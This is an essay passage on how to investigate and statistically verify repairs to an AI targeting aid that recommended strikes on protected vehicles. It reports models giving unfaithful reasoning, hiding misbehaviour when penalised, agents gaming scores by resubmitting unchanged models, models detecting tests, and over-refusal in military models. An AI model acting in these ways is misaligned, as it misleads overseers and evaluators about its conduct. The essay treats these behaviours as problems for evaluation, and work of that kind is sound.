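Ezell and colleagues also suggest asking at which stage the system went wrong. The aid might not have detected the red cross, or it might have detected it without connecting it to protected status. It might have made the connection but given it too little weight. Or it might have correctly ruled out the ambulance and then sent the crew the wrong coordinates. These categories describe the system's behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues stress that using them does not assume a human-like mind.

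Investigators have no settled method to follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages.

A single failure can have many causes. On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who blame an accumulation of smaller decisions. The targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Planners had little time, and the Pentagon had cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm. Some personnel also expected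 Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated information.

Palantir told the paper that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's earlier *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The data and the reliance on Maven could both be causes, because a stale entry does the most damage when the people using it believe a machine has checked it. Outsiders can't determine the cause because the Pentagon has not released its report and, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, intends to wait until after the elections.

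Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but a more relevant test would be to give it the Minab file exactly as it stood in February and see whether it flags the school. Even a pass would address only one of the causes the officials listed, and the school would still be at risk if the crew had no time to read the flag.

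### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many systems based on language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator will naturally look there first. If the aid wrote that it took the vehicle for an army truck, the cause may seem obvious.

To check whether such accounts are accurate, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a planted hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint changed its answer, and an accurate account would mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models have denied seeing a hint that they demonstrably used.

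Those two models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses evidence that the accuracy of these accounts depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So a good result on quiz questions would not show that an aid's explanations of its targeting are accurate.

Researchers have also cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the answer often stays the same, which suggests that it did not depend on the written steps. The paper explains that training scores the reasoning by whether the answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer without following the steps it wrote down. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that models sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the text.

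A targeting aid's explanations could easily mislead investigators in this way. Suppose a database labels a compound as military, but the aid's explanation for picking a vehicle there mentions only the vehicle's size and position on the road. The label works like the planted hint. Investigators can change only the label and run the case again. If the recommendation disappears, the label mattered even though the explanation didn't mention it.

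The written reasoning is still worth saving because it can suggest where to look. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for such thoughts can lead it to hide the bad behaviour. A developer who tries to fix an aid by training it to stop writing objectionable reasons may therefore improve its explanations without changing its recommendations.

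### Changing one thing at a time

Once investigators suspect a cause, they change that one thing and hold the rest constant. If they remove it, engineers call the test an ablation. xAI used ablations in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok published offensive posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three lines of Grok's instructions, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

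The lines were only part of the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI also said an update to other code had brought back a set of old instructions. Deleting the three lines would not prevent another update from restoring them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* doubts the company's explanation and notes that xAI publishes Grok's instructions but no detailed documentation of how it controls the model. Anyone with access to the same version could have checked the explanation by repeating the ablation.

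An ablation can also find damage that ordinary testing has missed. After several weeks of tests showed no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's answers short, according to its April 2026 account. Engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that this line had lowered performance by 3%.

Removing one possible cause at a time works less well when causes combine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's view that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. If two changes do harm only in combination, reversing either one will stop the failure, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the other played no part.

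A developer who is sure of the cause can also do harm by removing an older safeguard. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable word. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but it had been hiding the faulty shortcut described above. A crew whose aid has a temporary filter against ambulances should keep it until the retrained model has passed its tests with the filter switched off.

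Once a candidate fix is ready, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs: the four failed cases, close copies of them, and the 396 cases that the aid handled correctly. If the developer has retrained the model, added a filter and rewritten the crew's procedure all at once, a pass shows only that the combination works. If somebody later switches the filter off because it slows the aid down, the developer can't tell from that test whether the remaining changes are enough to prevent the failure.

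### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose nobody has repaired the aid and it still recommends attacking a protected vehicle in 1% of the cases where one is present. If the result of one case doesn't affect the others, the aid has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of passing 20 such cases in a row and a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing 100.

The same calculation gives the number of runs an operator should ask for. Call the highest acceptable failure rate *p* and the number of runs *n*. An aid that fails at rate *p* gets through all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a worse aid has a smaller chance. The operator wants that chance to be at most 5%:

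(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, *n* is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. After that many clean runs, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. This means that an aid with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular aid has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how plausible the fix was before the test.

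The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Conversely, after *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 400 clean runs, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

These numbers can mislead if the test cases are poorly chosen. Replaying one photograph 299 times tests the aid on only one ambulance, and if the aid always gives the same output for the same photograph, the other 298 runs add nothing. Three hundred frames from one afternoon's video of the same road are not much better. The cases must also resemble the ones the crew will meet, and they should not have been used in the fix.

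Another danger is that a developer will keep trying fixes until one passes by chance. Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs, and the developer tries five fixes that have no effect, testing each one 100 times. The chance that at least one of them passes every run is about 90%. Operators should ask how many versions the developer tested and see the results for all of them.

The rule also applies only when there are no failures. If the aid fails once in 299 runs, the developer can't dismiss that run as a fluke and still claim the 1% limit. A plan that allowed for one failure from the start would need 473 runs to support the same claim.

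### Comparing before and after

A developer may prefer to argue that the aid has improved. The old version failed in 4 of 400 cases. Suppose the new version fails in none of 400 comparable cases.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives the probability of a result at least this favorable if the fix had made no difference. In that case, each of the four failures in the 800 cases would be about as likely to fall in the new version's half as in the old version's. The chance that all four fall in the old half is then about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 16. The exact figure is 0.062 for the one-sided version of the test, which checks only for improvement. This is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

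This result is consistent with the zero-failure rule, which needed only 299 clean runs to put the rate below 1%, because the two tests make different comparisons. The zero-failure rule compares the new version with a limit that the operator chose, while Fisher's test compares it with the old version, whose true failure rate nobody knows exactly. The old version's four failures in 400 cases are compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If its true rate were 0.3%, it would get through 400 cases without a failure about 30% of the time. The new version's 400 clean runs are therefore good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, but weaker evidence that it fails less often than the old one.

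The p-value from Fisher's exact test would fall below 0.05 with about 445 clean cases. I don't think the difference between 400 and 445 cases matters much, though, and a p-value of 0.062 is not evidence that the fix failed.

If an old version had failed in 40 of 400 cases and the new one failed in 10 of 400, the improvement would be beyond reasonable doubt, but the new version would still recommend attacks on 2.5% of the ambulances. A crew deciding whether to use the aid needs to know the new version's failure rate. Comparing the two versions is more useful for judging whether the developer's explanation of the failure was right.

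### Improvement without a fix

Even a real fall in the number of failures may not be due to the fix. Developers tend to repair a system just after it has done badly, and a system chosen for its bad results will usually do better next time even without a repair. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 20 crews have identical aids, each of which fails in 0.5% of the relevant cases. Over 400 cases each crew should see two failures on average, but by chance about three of the 20 will see four or more. Commanders send those aids back, and the developer returns them with a new version number and no other change. Over the next 400 cases, each returned aid has an 86% chance of recording fewer than four failures. Together they will average two again, so the new version will appear to have cut failures by half or more.

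The same thing happens in medicine. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains that people seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they often improve afterwards even if the treatment is useless. Doctors use a placebo group to allow for this. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without a comparable control group, this effect is easily mistaken for the benefit of a programme.

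The four recorded cases were also selected because the aid failed on them. If the aid's output varies by chance, and the old version picks the ambulance in only 30% of replays of each case, then an unrepaired aid has a 24% chance of passing all four when each is retested once. Running each case many times on both versions removes this problem.

The developer can keep the old version of the aid running on a separate computer, with no connection to the crew, and give it every new case that the repaired aid handles. If the old version also handles them all without a failure, the cases were easy or the original bad run was partly bad luck, and the repaired aid's clean results are weak evidence that the fix worked.

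## Re-evaluation on fresh cases

The repaired aid may pass the four recorded cases only because the developer retrained it on them. It might have learned not to pick white vehicles on that stretch of road, but still pick the next ambulance.

OpenAI researchers found that old failures were a poor guide to how later models behaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether a new ChatGPT model would misbehave more or less often than the previous one. In the first, they used prompts on which earlier models had failed. In the second, they took a random sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Where the rate of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the old failures predicted the direction of the change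 54% of the time, close to chance, and the replayed conversations predicted it 92% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because the comparison covers at most 27 changes (nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases).

### Writing the cases

People who did not work on the fix should write the fresh cases, and only after the fix is finished. Developers tend to test for the cause they have in mind. A developer who blames muddy emblems will write cases with muddy emblems, and may not think of an ambulance seen from above with an unmarked roof. If the cases exist before the fix is finished, someone may adjust the fix to suit them, perhaps without meaning to.

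Some of the cases should be copies of a single scene, each with one feature changed. Testers could start from a scene in which the aid correctly did not recommend attacking an ambulance, and cover the emblem. They could then restore the emblem and switch from daylight to a thermal camera, or reword the crew's request from "list the vehicles" to "list the threats". None of these changes makes the ambulance a lawful target, so if the aid recommends attacking it after one of them, the testers know which change caused the error. If the fix includes a new procedure for the crew, testers should also vary the time available, because a crew that double-checks every vehicle when it has five minutes may skip the check when it has twenty seconds.

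Other cases should keep what made the original recommendation wrong and change everything else, such as a soldier with his hands up or a field hospital in a school gym. The set should also include lawful targets that look like protected ones, such as a white pick-up with a machine gun on the back. An aid that has only learned to ignore white vehicles would handle the ambulances correctly but wrongly ignore the pick-up.

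Once a developer has seen which cases the aid failed and adjusted the aid in response, those cases are no longer a fresh test, and the next version needs new ones. For this reason, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that independent bodies keep test cases under controlled access.

Kaur also recommends that evaluators publish their criteria before anyone decides whether to release the system. For the aid, this would mean settling the number of cases, what counts as a failure, and how many failures are allowed. Suppose the aid picks one ambulance in 300 cases. Somebody will point out that smoke hid most of the vehicle and no human would have recognised it. The objection may be fair, but the testers should have decided how visible a vehicle must be before they knew which case the aid would fail.

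Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same. The results did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66), and they reported that alongside the more favorable comparison with old failures. They changed their forecasting method after the new model's release, but froze the forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in use.

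The tester should be independent because, as Kaur argues, better methods do not remove a developer's conflict of interest. The tester should also judge whether the test could support the developer's claim. But outsiders usually have worse material to test with. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. A military unit may be better placed than most outsiders because it can give a tester its own field recordings.

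### Regression tests and overcorrection

When testers rerun the 396 cases that the old version handled correctly, they should examine each new failure. If the new version fails six, those six may have something in common, such as vehicles under trees.

A repair can look successful if nobody checks whether it damaged the model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then tried several ways of removing the behavior. One method trained the model away from its own bad examples. In a small model, it cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, worse than guessing. It had stopped cheating on those questions largely because it had stopped giving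 usable answers. Anyone who measured only cheating would have chosen this method over the ones that worked.

In a targeting aid, the most likely damage of this kind is overcorrection, where the aid now holds back from lawful targets as well. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested unmodified language models on questions about military conduct, found few outright refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, refused 9 questions, or 1.7%. But refusals tended to fall on questions with serious consequences, such as when the rules of engagement authorise an attack or how to handle detainees. This suggests checking for overcorrection on such questions, because an aid could have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse when its crew most needs it.

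Refusals are also hard to count. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes new test sets of questions that soldiers might realistically ask and current models are likely to refuse. A search for typical refusal phrases could not distinguish a flat refusal from an evasive answer or a lack of information. A second language model, judging the answers without that search, often marked full answers as refusals. A targeting aid may also leave a tank off its list without refusing anything, and testers will notice only if they know which lawful targets were in the scene.

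If the aid has overcorrected, the developer will want to retrain it to be less cautious, which could undo the original repair or cause new problems. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) warns that a defence ministry retraining a model to refuse less could end up with one that deceives its users. The paper's experiments suggest this is far from inevitable. Training on flawed computer code caused broad misbehaviour consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and it appeared late in training, so stopping earlier could avoid it. Still, the retraining is another fix, so the aid should go through the ambulance cases again afterwards.

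### Why a thousand runs may count for few

A developer might report that the repaired aid passed all 1,000 test runs. If those were 10 scenarios run 100 times each, they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 different scenarios would be, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. For *n* runs in total and *m* runs of each scenario, the effective sample size is:

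*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

This is roughly the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. With a correlation of 0.2, the developer's 1,000 runs are worth 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 48. The same 1,000 runs would be worth far more if the developer spread them over more scenarios:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 48 |
| 50 | 20 | 208 |
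| 100 | 10 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Running those 10 scenarios more times would barely help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 10/0.2, or 50. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but 48 would put it only below about 6%. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size this way is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

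The correlation may be higher than 0.2. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For programming tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeating the runs narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model and by at most 23%. These tasks differ from targeting, so testers should estimate the correlation for the aid itself.

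A test without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The old version does fail, which is another reason to run it on the same cases, although its failures may cluster differently from the new version's.

Ignoring the correlation can cause a large error. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values that language models express, uses 225 short stories and 6,750 runs. According to its calculations, treating every run as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

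Scenarios that are similar but not identical also provide less evidence than independent ones. If testers write 25 versions of each of 12 basic scenes, and cases from the same scene have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 88 independent cases. Changing one feature at a time helps testers find what triggers a failure, but it is a poor way to build a large independent sample. A good re-evaluation probably needs both these variations and independent scenarios, with separate results for each.

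Operators should also ask what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's published account of its older Claude 2 model, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half the answers were bad. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that drew harmful answers but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to someone who receives one answer at a time.

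### Experiments on repairing language models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, gives some direct evidence on whether repairing a narrow fault helps in cases that the repair did not use. AI agents looked for ways to retrain small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five sets of tests, but not the test questions. The researchers kept back another set that the agents did not know about, and used the operating system to block access to it.

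The top-scoring repair beat the unrepaired model on the hidden set for all ten failures. The researchers then used the hidden set to choose among the leading repairs, so it was no longer a fresh test of the one they chose. They tested that repair with a separate tool called Petri, which simulates conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The repaired models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

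Chen and colleagues measured success on unseen cases, and the repairs worked there too. But when the agents had only one set of tests to improve on, the result did not generalise. A developer who builds a fix from four ambulance recordings is in much the same position, and should collect a wider range of examples before retraining.

The size of the improvement is less certain. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. But the humans had one attempt each, and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy scores. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported repairs came from a cheating attempt. Limiting the number of submissions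 would remove much of the temptation to cheat, for human developers as well.

Chen and colleagues tested for damage to mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledge that the repairs may have harmed other abilities. They rejected a repair only if the repaired model's range of plausible scores lay entirely below the original model's. This rule can allow large losses when the test is small. If the targeting aid found 90% of 200 lawful targets before the repair, its score would have to fall to about 80% before the two 95% ranges separated. An operator could instead set the largest acceptable loss, such as two percentage points, and require enough test cases to rule out a larger one.

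The study did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training, but He and colleagues' experiments bear on this. In the larger of their two models, ordinary retraining on correct answers reduced cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%. After they trained the repaired model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, the rate rose to 11.1%, still below the 26.1% recorded before the model was taught to cheat. When they instead repaired the model with a new method, which made it practise recovering from half-finished bad answers, the rate rose less, from 2.0% to 4.1%. In a second experiment, on models that gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions, the unrelated training made little difference. A repair can therefore weaken during a seemingly unrelated update, and operators would be wise to repeat the ambulance tests after every retraining.

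A repaired model can also still misbehave in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the models on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and harmful answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. When the instructions resembled a coding task, as in the insecure-code training, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher.

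The rate of harmful answers was still only 0.41%, so the repair had mostly worked. But a test with 200 questions of this kind would find no harmful answers about 44% of the time, and a test with no such questions would never find them. The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones from the start. They trained one model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

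If the developer of the targeting aid finds that the training data contained mislabelled ambulances in pictures from one type of drone, the re-evaluation should include many pictures from that drone, even if the crew now uses another. Testers who sampled evenly from all the available imagery might include hardly any.

### Systems that can tell they are in a test

An aid that only recognises images cannot recognise that it is being tested, but it may still do better on clean test pictures than on images from the crew's camera. An aid built on a language model might recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

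It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how models behave. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied training intended to stop models from acting covertly (Schoen and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly. Recognising the test could therefore explain part of any improvement after such training. But the same source cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which a similar change had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The effect seems to depend on the model, so results for one system don't reliably predict results for another.

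Testers can't determine whether a model is aware of a test just by checking whether it mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. This comparison helps identify tests that look artificial, but the report notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. In Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rate in real ones. Replaying is harder when a system uses tools, because the tester has to simulate the tools' output. For programming work at OpenAI, another model mistook the simulator's records for the real ones only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original records, the code as it had stood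 at the time and other aids. A rate of 50% would mean that the model judging the records could not tell them apart.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes another method, which adds a test at the end of a recording of real use. A targeting unit could similarly replay an ordinary patrol through the aid and insert an ambulance near the end.

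The task itself may still reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real life, so a model could reasonably suspect it is being tested. This should be less of a problem for a targeting aid, whose ordinary work is high-stakes. But a test with an ambulance in every scene wouldn't look like a normal patrol, so testers should mix the ambulance scenes with many routine ones.

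Realistic tests can miss failures too. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real software closely enough. They also point out that a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

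Testers can also make unannounced checks while the system is in use. If the system is a targeting aid, they must not show a planted ambulance to a crew with live weapons. They could give the planted scene to a second copy of the aid running on the same live feed, though that would not show how the crew reacts. An exercise without live ammunition would include the crew, but both the aid and the crew may recognise that it is an exercise. Either way, the crew should know that such checks take place, even if they don't know when, or they may stop believing what the screen shows them.

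Researchers can also look for test awareness inside the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To train some of these probes, researchers tell the model in one statement that it is talking to a real user, and in a paired statement that it is talking to an evaluator. They can also alter the internal activity to make the model act as if it were more or less aware of a test. With the targeting aid, researchers could run the ambulance cases normally, then again with the internal signs of test awareness suppressed. If the bad recommendations came back, the aid's good results would probably depend on recognising the test.

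The experiment has weaknesses. A probe trained on explicit statements may respond to their wording and miss cases where the model has inferred the same thing from the scene. Altering the model's internal activity may disturb its other behaviour, so testers would need to compare the results with those of random alterations of the same size. Abdelnabi and Salem, in a 2025 study cited by the same paper, found that the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. Testers also need access to the model's internals. A crew with a finished product normally has none, and would have to rely on the developer or find an independent laboratory to which the developer will grant access.

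## What a record built up in use can prove

A crew without access to the aid's internals can still keep a record of what the aid does in use. The record reflects the crew's own cameras, weather and haste, which a test set only approximates. It can also reveal rare failures that a test would probably miss. A failure that happens once in 2,000 exposures has about a 14% chance of appearing in a test of 300 cases, but a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 exposures in use.

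A long record can also show a trend. Suppose the aid fails 6 times in 1,000 exposures, with 5 of the failures in the second half. The overall failure rate of 0.6% doesn't show this. If nothing had changed, at least 5 of the 6 would still fall in the second half about 11% of the time, so the pattern is a reason to look for a cause but doesn't prove that the aid is getting worse.

The drawback is that every failure in such a record is a real recommendation to attack a protected vehicle. While the record builds up, either the crew has to check every recommendation or the unit has to run the repaired aid on the live feed without showing the crew its output.

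### What counts as an exposure

The right unit for counting failures depends on when a system can fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, they recommend the probability of failure each time it has to act. Safety-related flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so they suggest counting these failures per flight.

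For this purpose the targeting aid is more like the reactor shutdown. Suppose a unit reports 500 missions and 3,000 hours without a recurrence, but the aid encountered only 60 protected vehicles near military targets in that time. Only those 60 encounters count toward the clean record. By the rule of three, the failure rate per encounter could still be as high as 5%, five times the rate before the fix.

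Operators should define an exposure before they start counting. A reasonable definition is one protected vehicle near a possible target while the aid is making recommendations. An ambulance parked in view for ten minutes then counts once, although it appears in thousands of video frames. Six ambulances in a convoy would count as six, but they would provide less information than six separate encounters, just as repeated runs of one test scenario provide less than runs of different scenarios. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors need not assume that tests are independent.

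The aid's own labels are a poor way to find exposures. If the aid mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and recommends attacking it, a count of the vehicles labelled as ambulances will leave out both the failure and the exposure. People need to search the recordings, or at least a random sample of them.

Without a count of exposures, operators can compare the kinds of failure but not how often they happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage data but, as the paper notes, it can't measure crash rates. Suppose that 4 of the aid's 60 bad recommendations involved protected vehicles before the fix, and 1 of 15 did afterwards. The share is the same, but the aid may now make bad recommendations a quarter as often, or the crew may have used it a quarter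 as much.

### What clean exposures show about the fix

Bayesian updating is a way to revise a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose the crew thinks it equally likely that the fix cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% or that it did nothing. An unrepaired aid has a 37% chance of getting through 100 exposures without a failure, and a repaired one has a 90% chance. Because the crew started with even odds, the chance that the fix did nothing is now

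0.37 / (0.37 + 0.90) ≈ 0.29

or 29%. After 300 clean exposures it is about 6%. A more sceptical crew, which starts with an 80% chance that the fix did nothing, needs more evidence to reach the same point:

| Clean exposures | Chance the fix did nothing, starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 29% | 62% |
| 300 | 6% | 21% |
| 500 | 1% | 4% |

The chance that the fix did nothing falls slowly because a single clean exposure is nearly as likely from an unrepaired aid (99%) as from a repaired one (99.9%). But a failure is ten times as likely from the unrepaired aid, so one failure cancels out about 254 clean exposures. If the aid picks an ambulance after 300 clean exposures, the chance that the fix did nothing rises from 6% to 40%.

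The starting odds should come from earlier tests. A developer who has reproduced the failure, confirmed the cause and passed an independent re-evaluation deserves better odds than one who has only sent a new version number. The starting odds matter most when the claim is ambitious. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor practically has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

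This calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the fix made the aid worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time without seeing a new fault seems to be the only way to be confident the fix hasn't added one. But a crew can rule out a disastrous fix much sooner than it can confirm that a fix worked. If the fix had raised the failure rate to 5%, the aid would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 exposures without a failure.

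### Whether the old record still counts

If the crew has no particular view of how well the repair worked and wants to estimate the failure rate directly, a common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the expected failure rate after *f* failures in *n* exposures is (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The result depends heavily on what the crew does with the old version's 4 failures in 400 cases. It could count them in full, count them at half weight (as 2 in 200), or wipe them:

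| New clean exposures | Old record in full | Half weight | Wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24% | 1.49% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.36% | 0.25% | 0.10% |

At first, wiping the record hurts the developer because it leaves the crew with no evidence that the aid works at all. After about 100 clean exposures, the three methods give the same result, and after that wiping the record helps the developer. Operators should choose a method before the new data arrive, as they should with the criteria for a re-evaluation.

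The choice also changes how likely the crew should think it is that the next 1,000 exposures will be clean. After 1,000 clean exposures, that chance is about 50% if the old record doesn't count, but only about 7% if it counts in full. The 50% matches a general result in Littlewood and Strigini that, for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing.

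Engineers usually discard a system's record when the system changes. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) reports that the generally recommended statistical methods assume that any change to a system, or to how people use it, invalidates the earlier evidence. A developer whose product has an excellent record loses useful evidence under this assumption, while one whose product has just picked four ambulances benefits from it. In either case, the developer should not keep the 396 good results and drop the 4 bad ones.

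Littlewood and colleagues show that counting the old record in full can be too optimistic, even though it holds the old failures against the new version. This is true even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Wherever the old version might have been terrible, the new one could still be mediocre, bad enough to do harm but good enough to pass the test. It takes many clean results to rule this out. Applying their method to the aid, with the old record in full and 1,000 clean exposures, gives a worst-case expected failure rate of about 0.48% instead of 0.36%.

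Doubt about whether the new version is an improvement makes the worst case much worse. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than an old one that probably fails about once in 1,000 uses. To claim a failure rate of roughly 1 in 8,800, the assessor needs 100,000 failure-free runs, whereas the classical zero-failure formula requires 40,394 at 99% confidence. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously assume 50% confidence that the new version is no worse, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it.

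They concede that such bounds may be too pessimistic to use directly in a safety argument, but recommend them as a check on more optimistic methods. That seems a sensible use for the targeting crew too. If a developer's claim depends on everyone being certain that the fix did no damage, the crew should ask how anyone could be certain of that.

### Restarted counts and repeated looks

An operator might require 299 clean exposures in a row and restart the count at zero after each failure. Even an unrepaired aid will eventually pass this test. An aid with a 1% failure rate takes about 1,900 exposures on average to reach 299 in a row, and recommends attacks on about 19 protected vehicles along the way. The full record, with about 19 failures in 1,900 exposures, would still show a failure rate of 1%. The count should restart only when the aid has changed.

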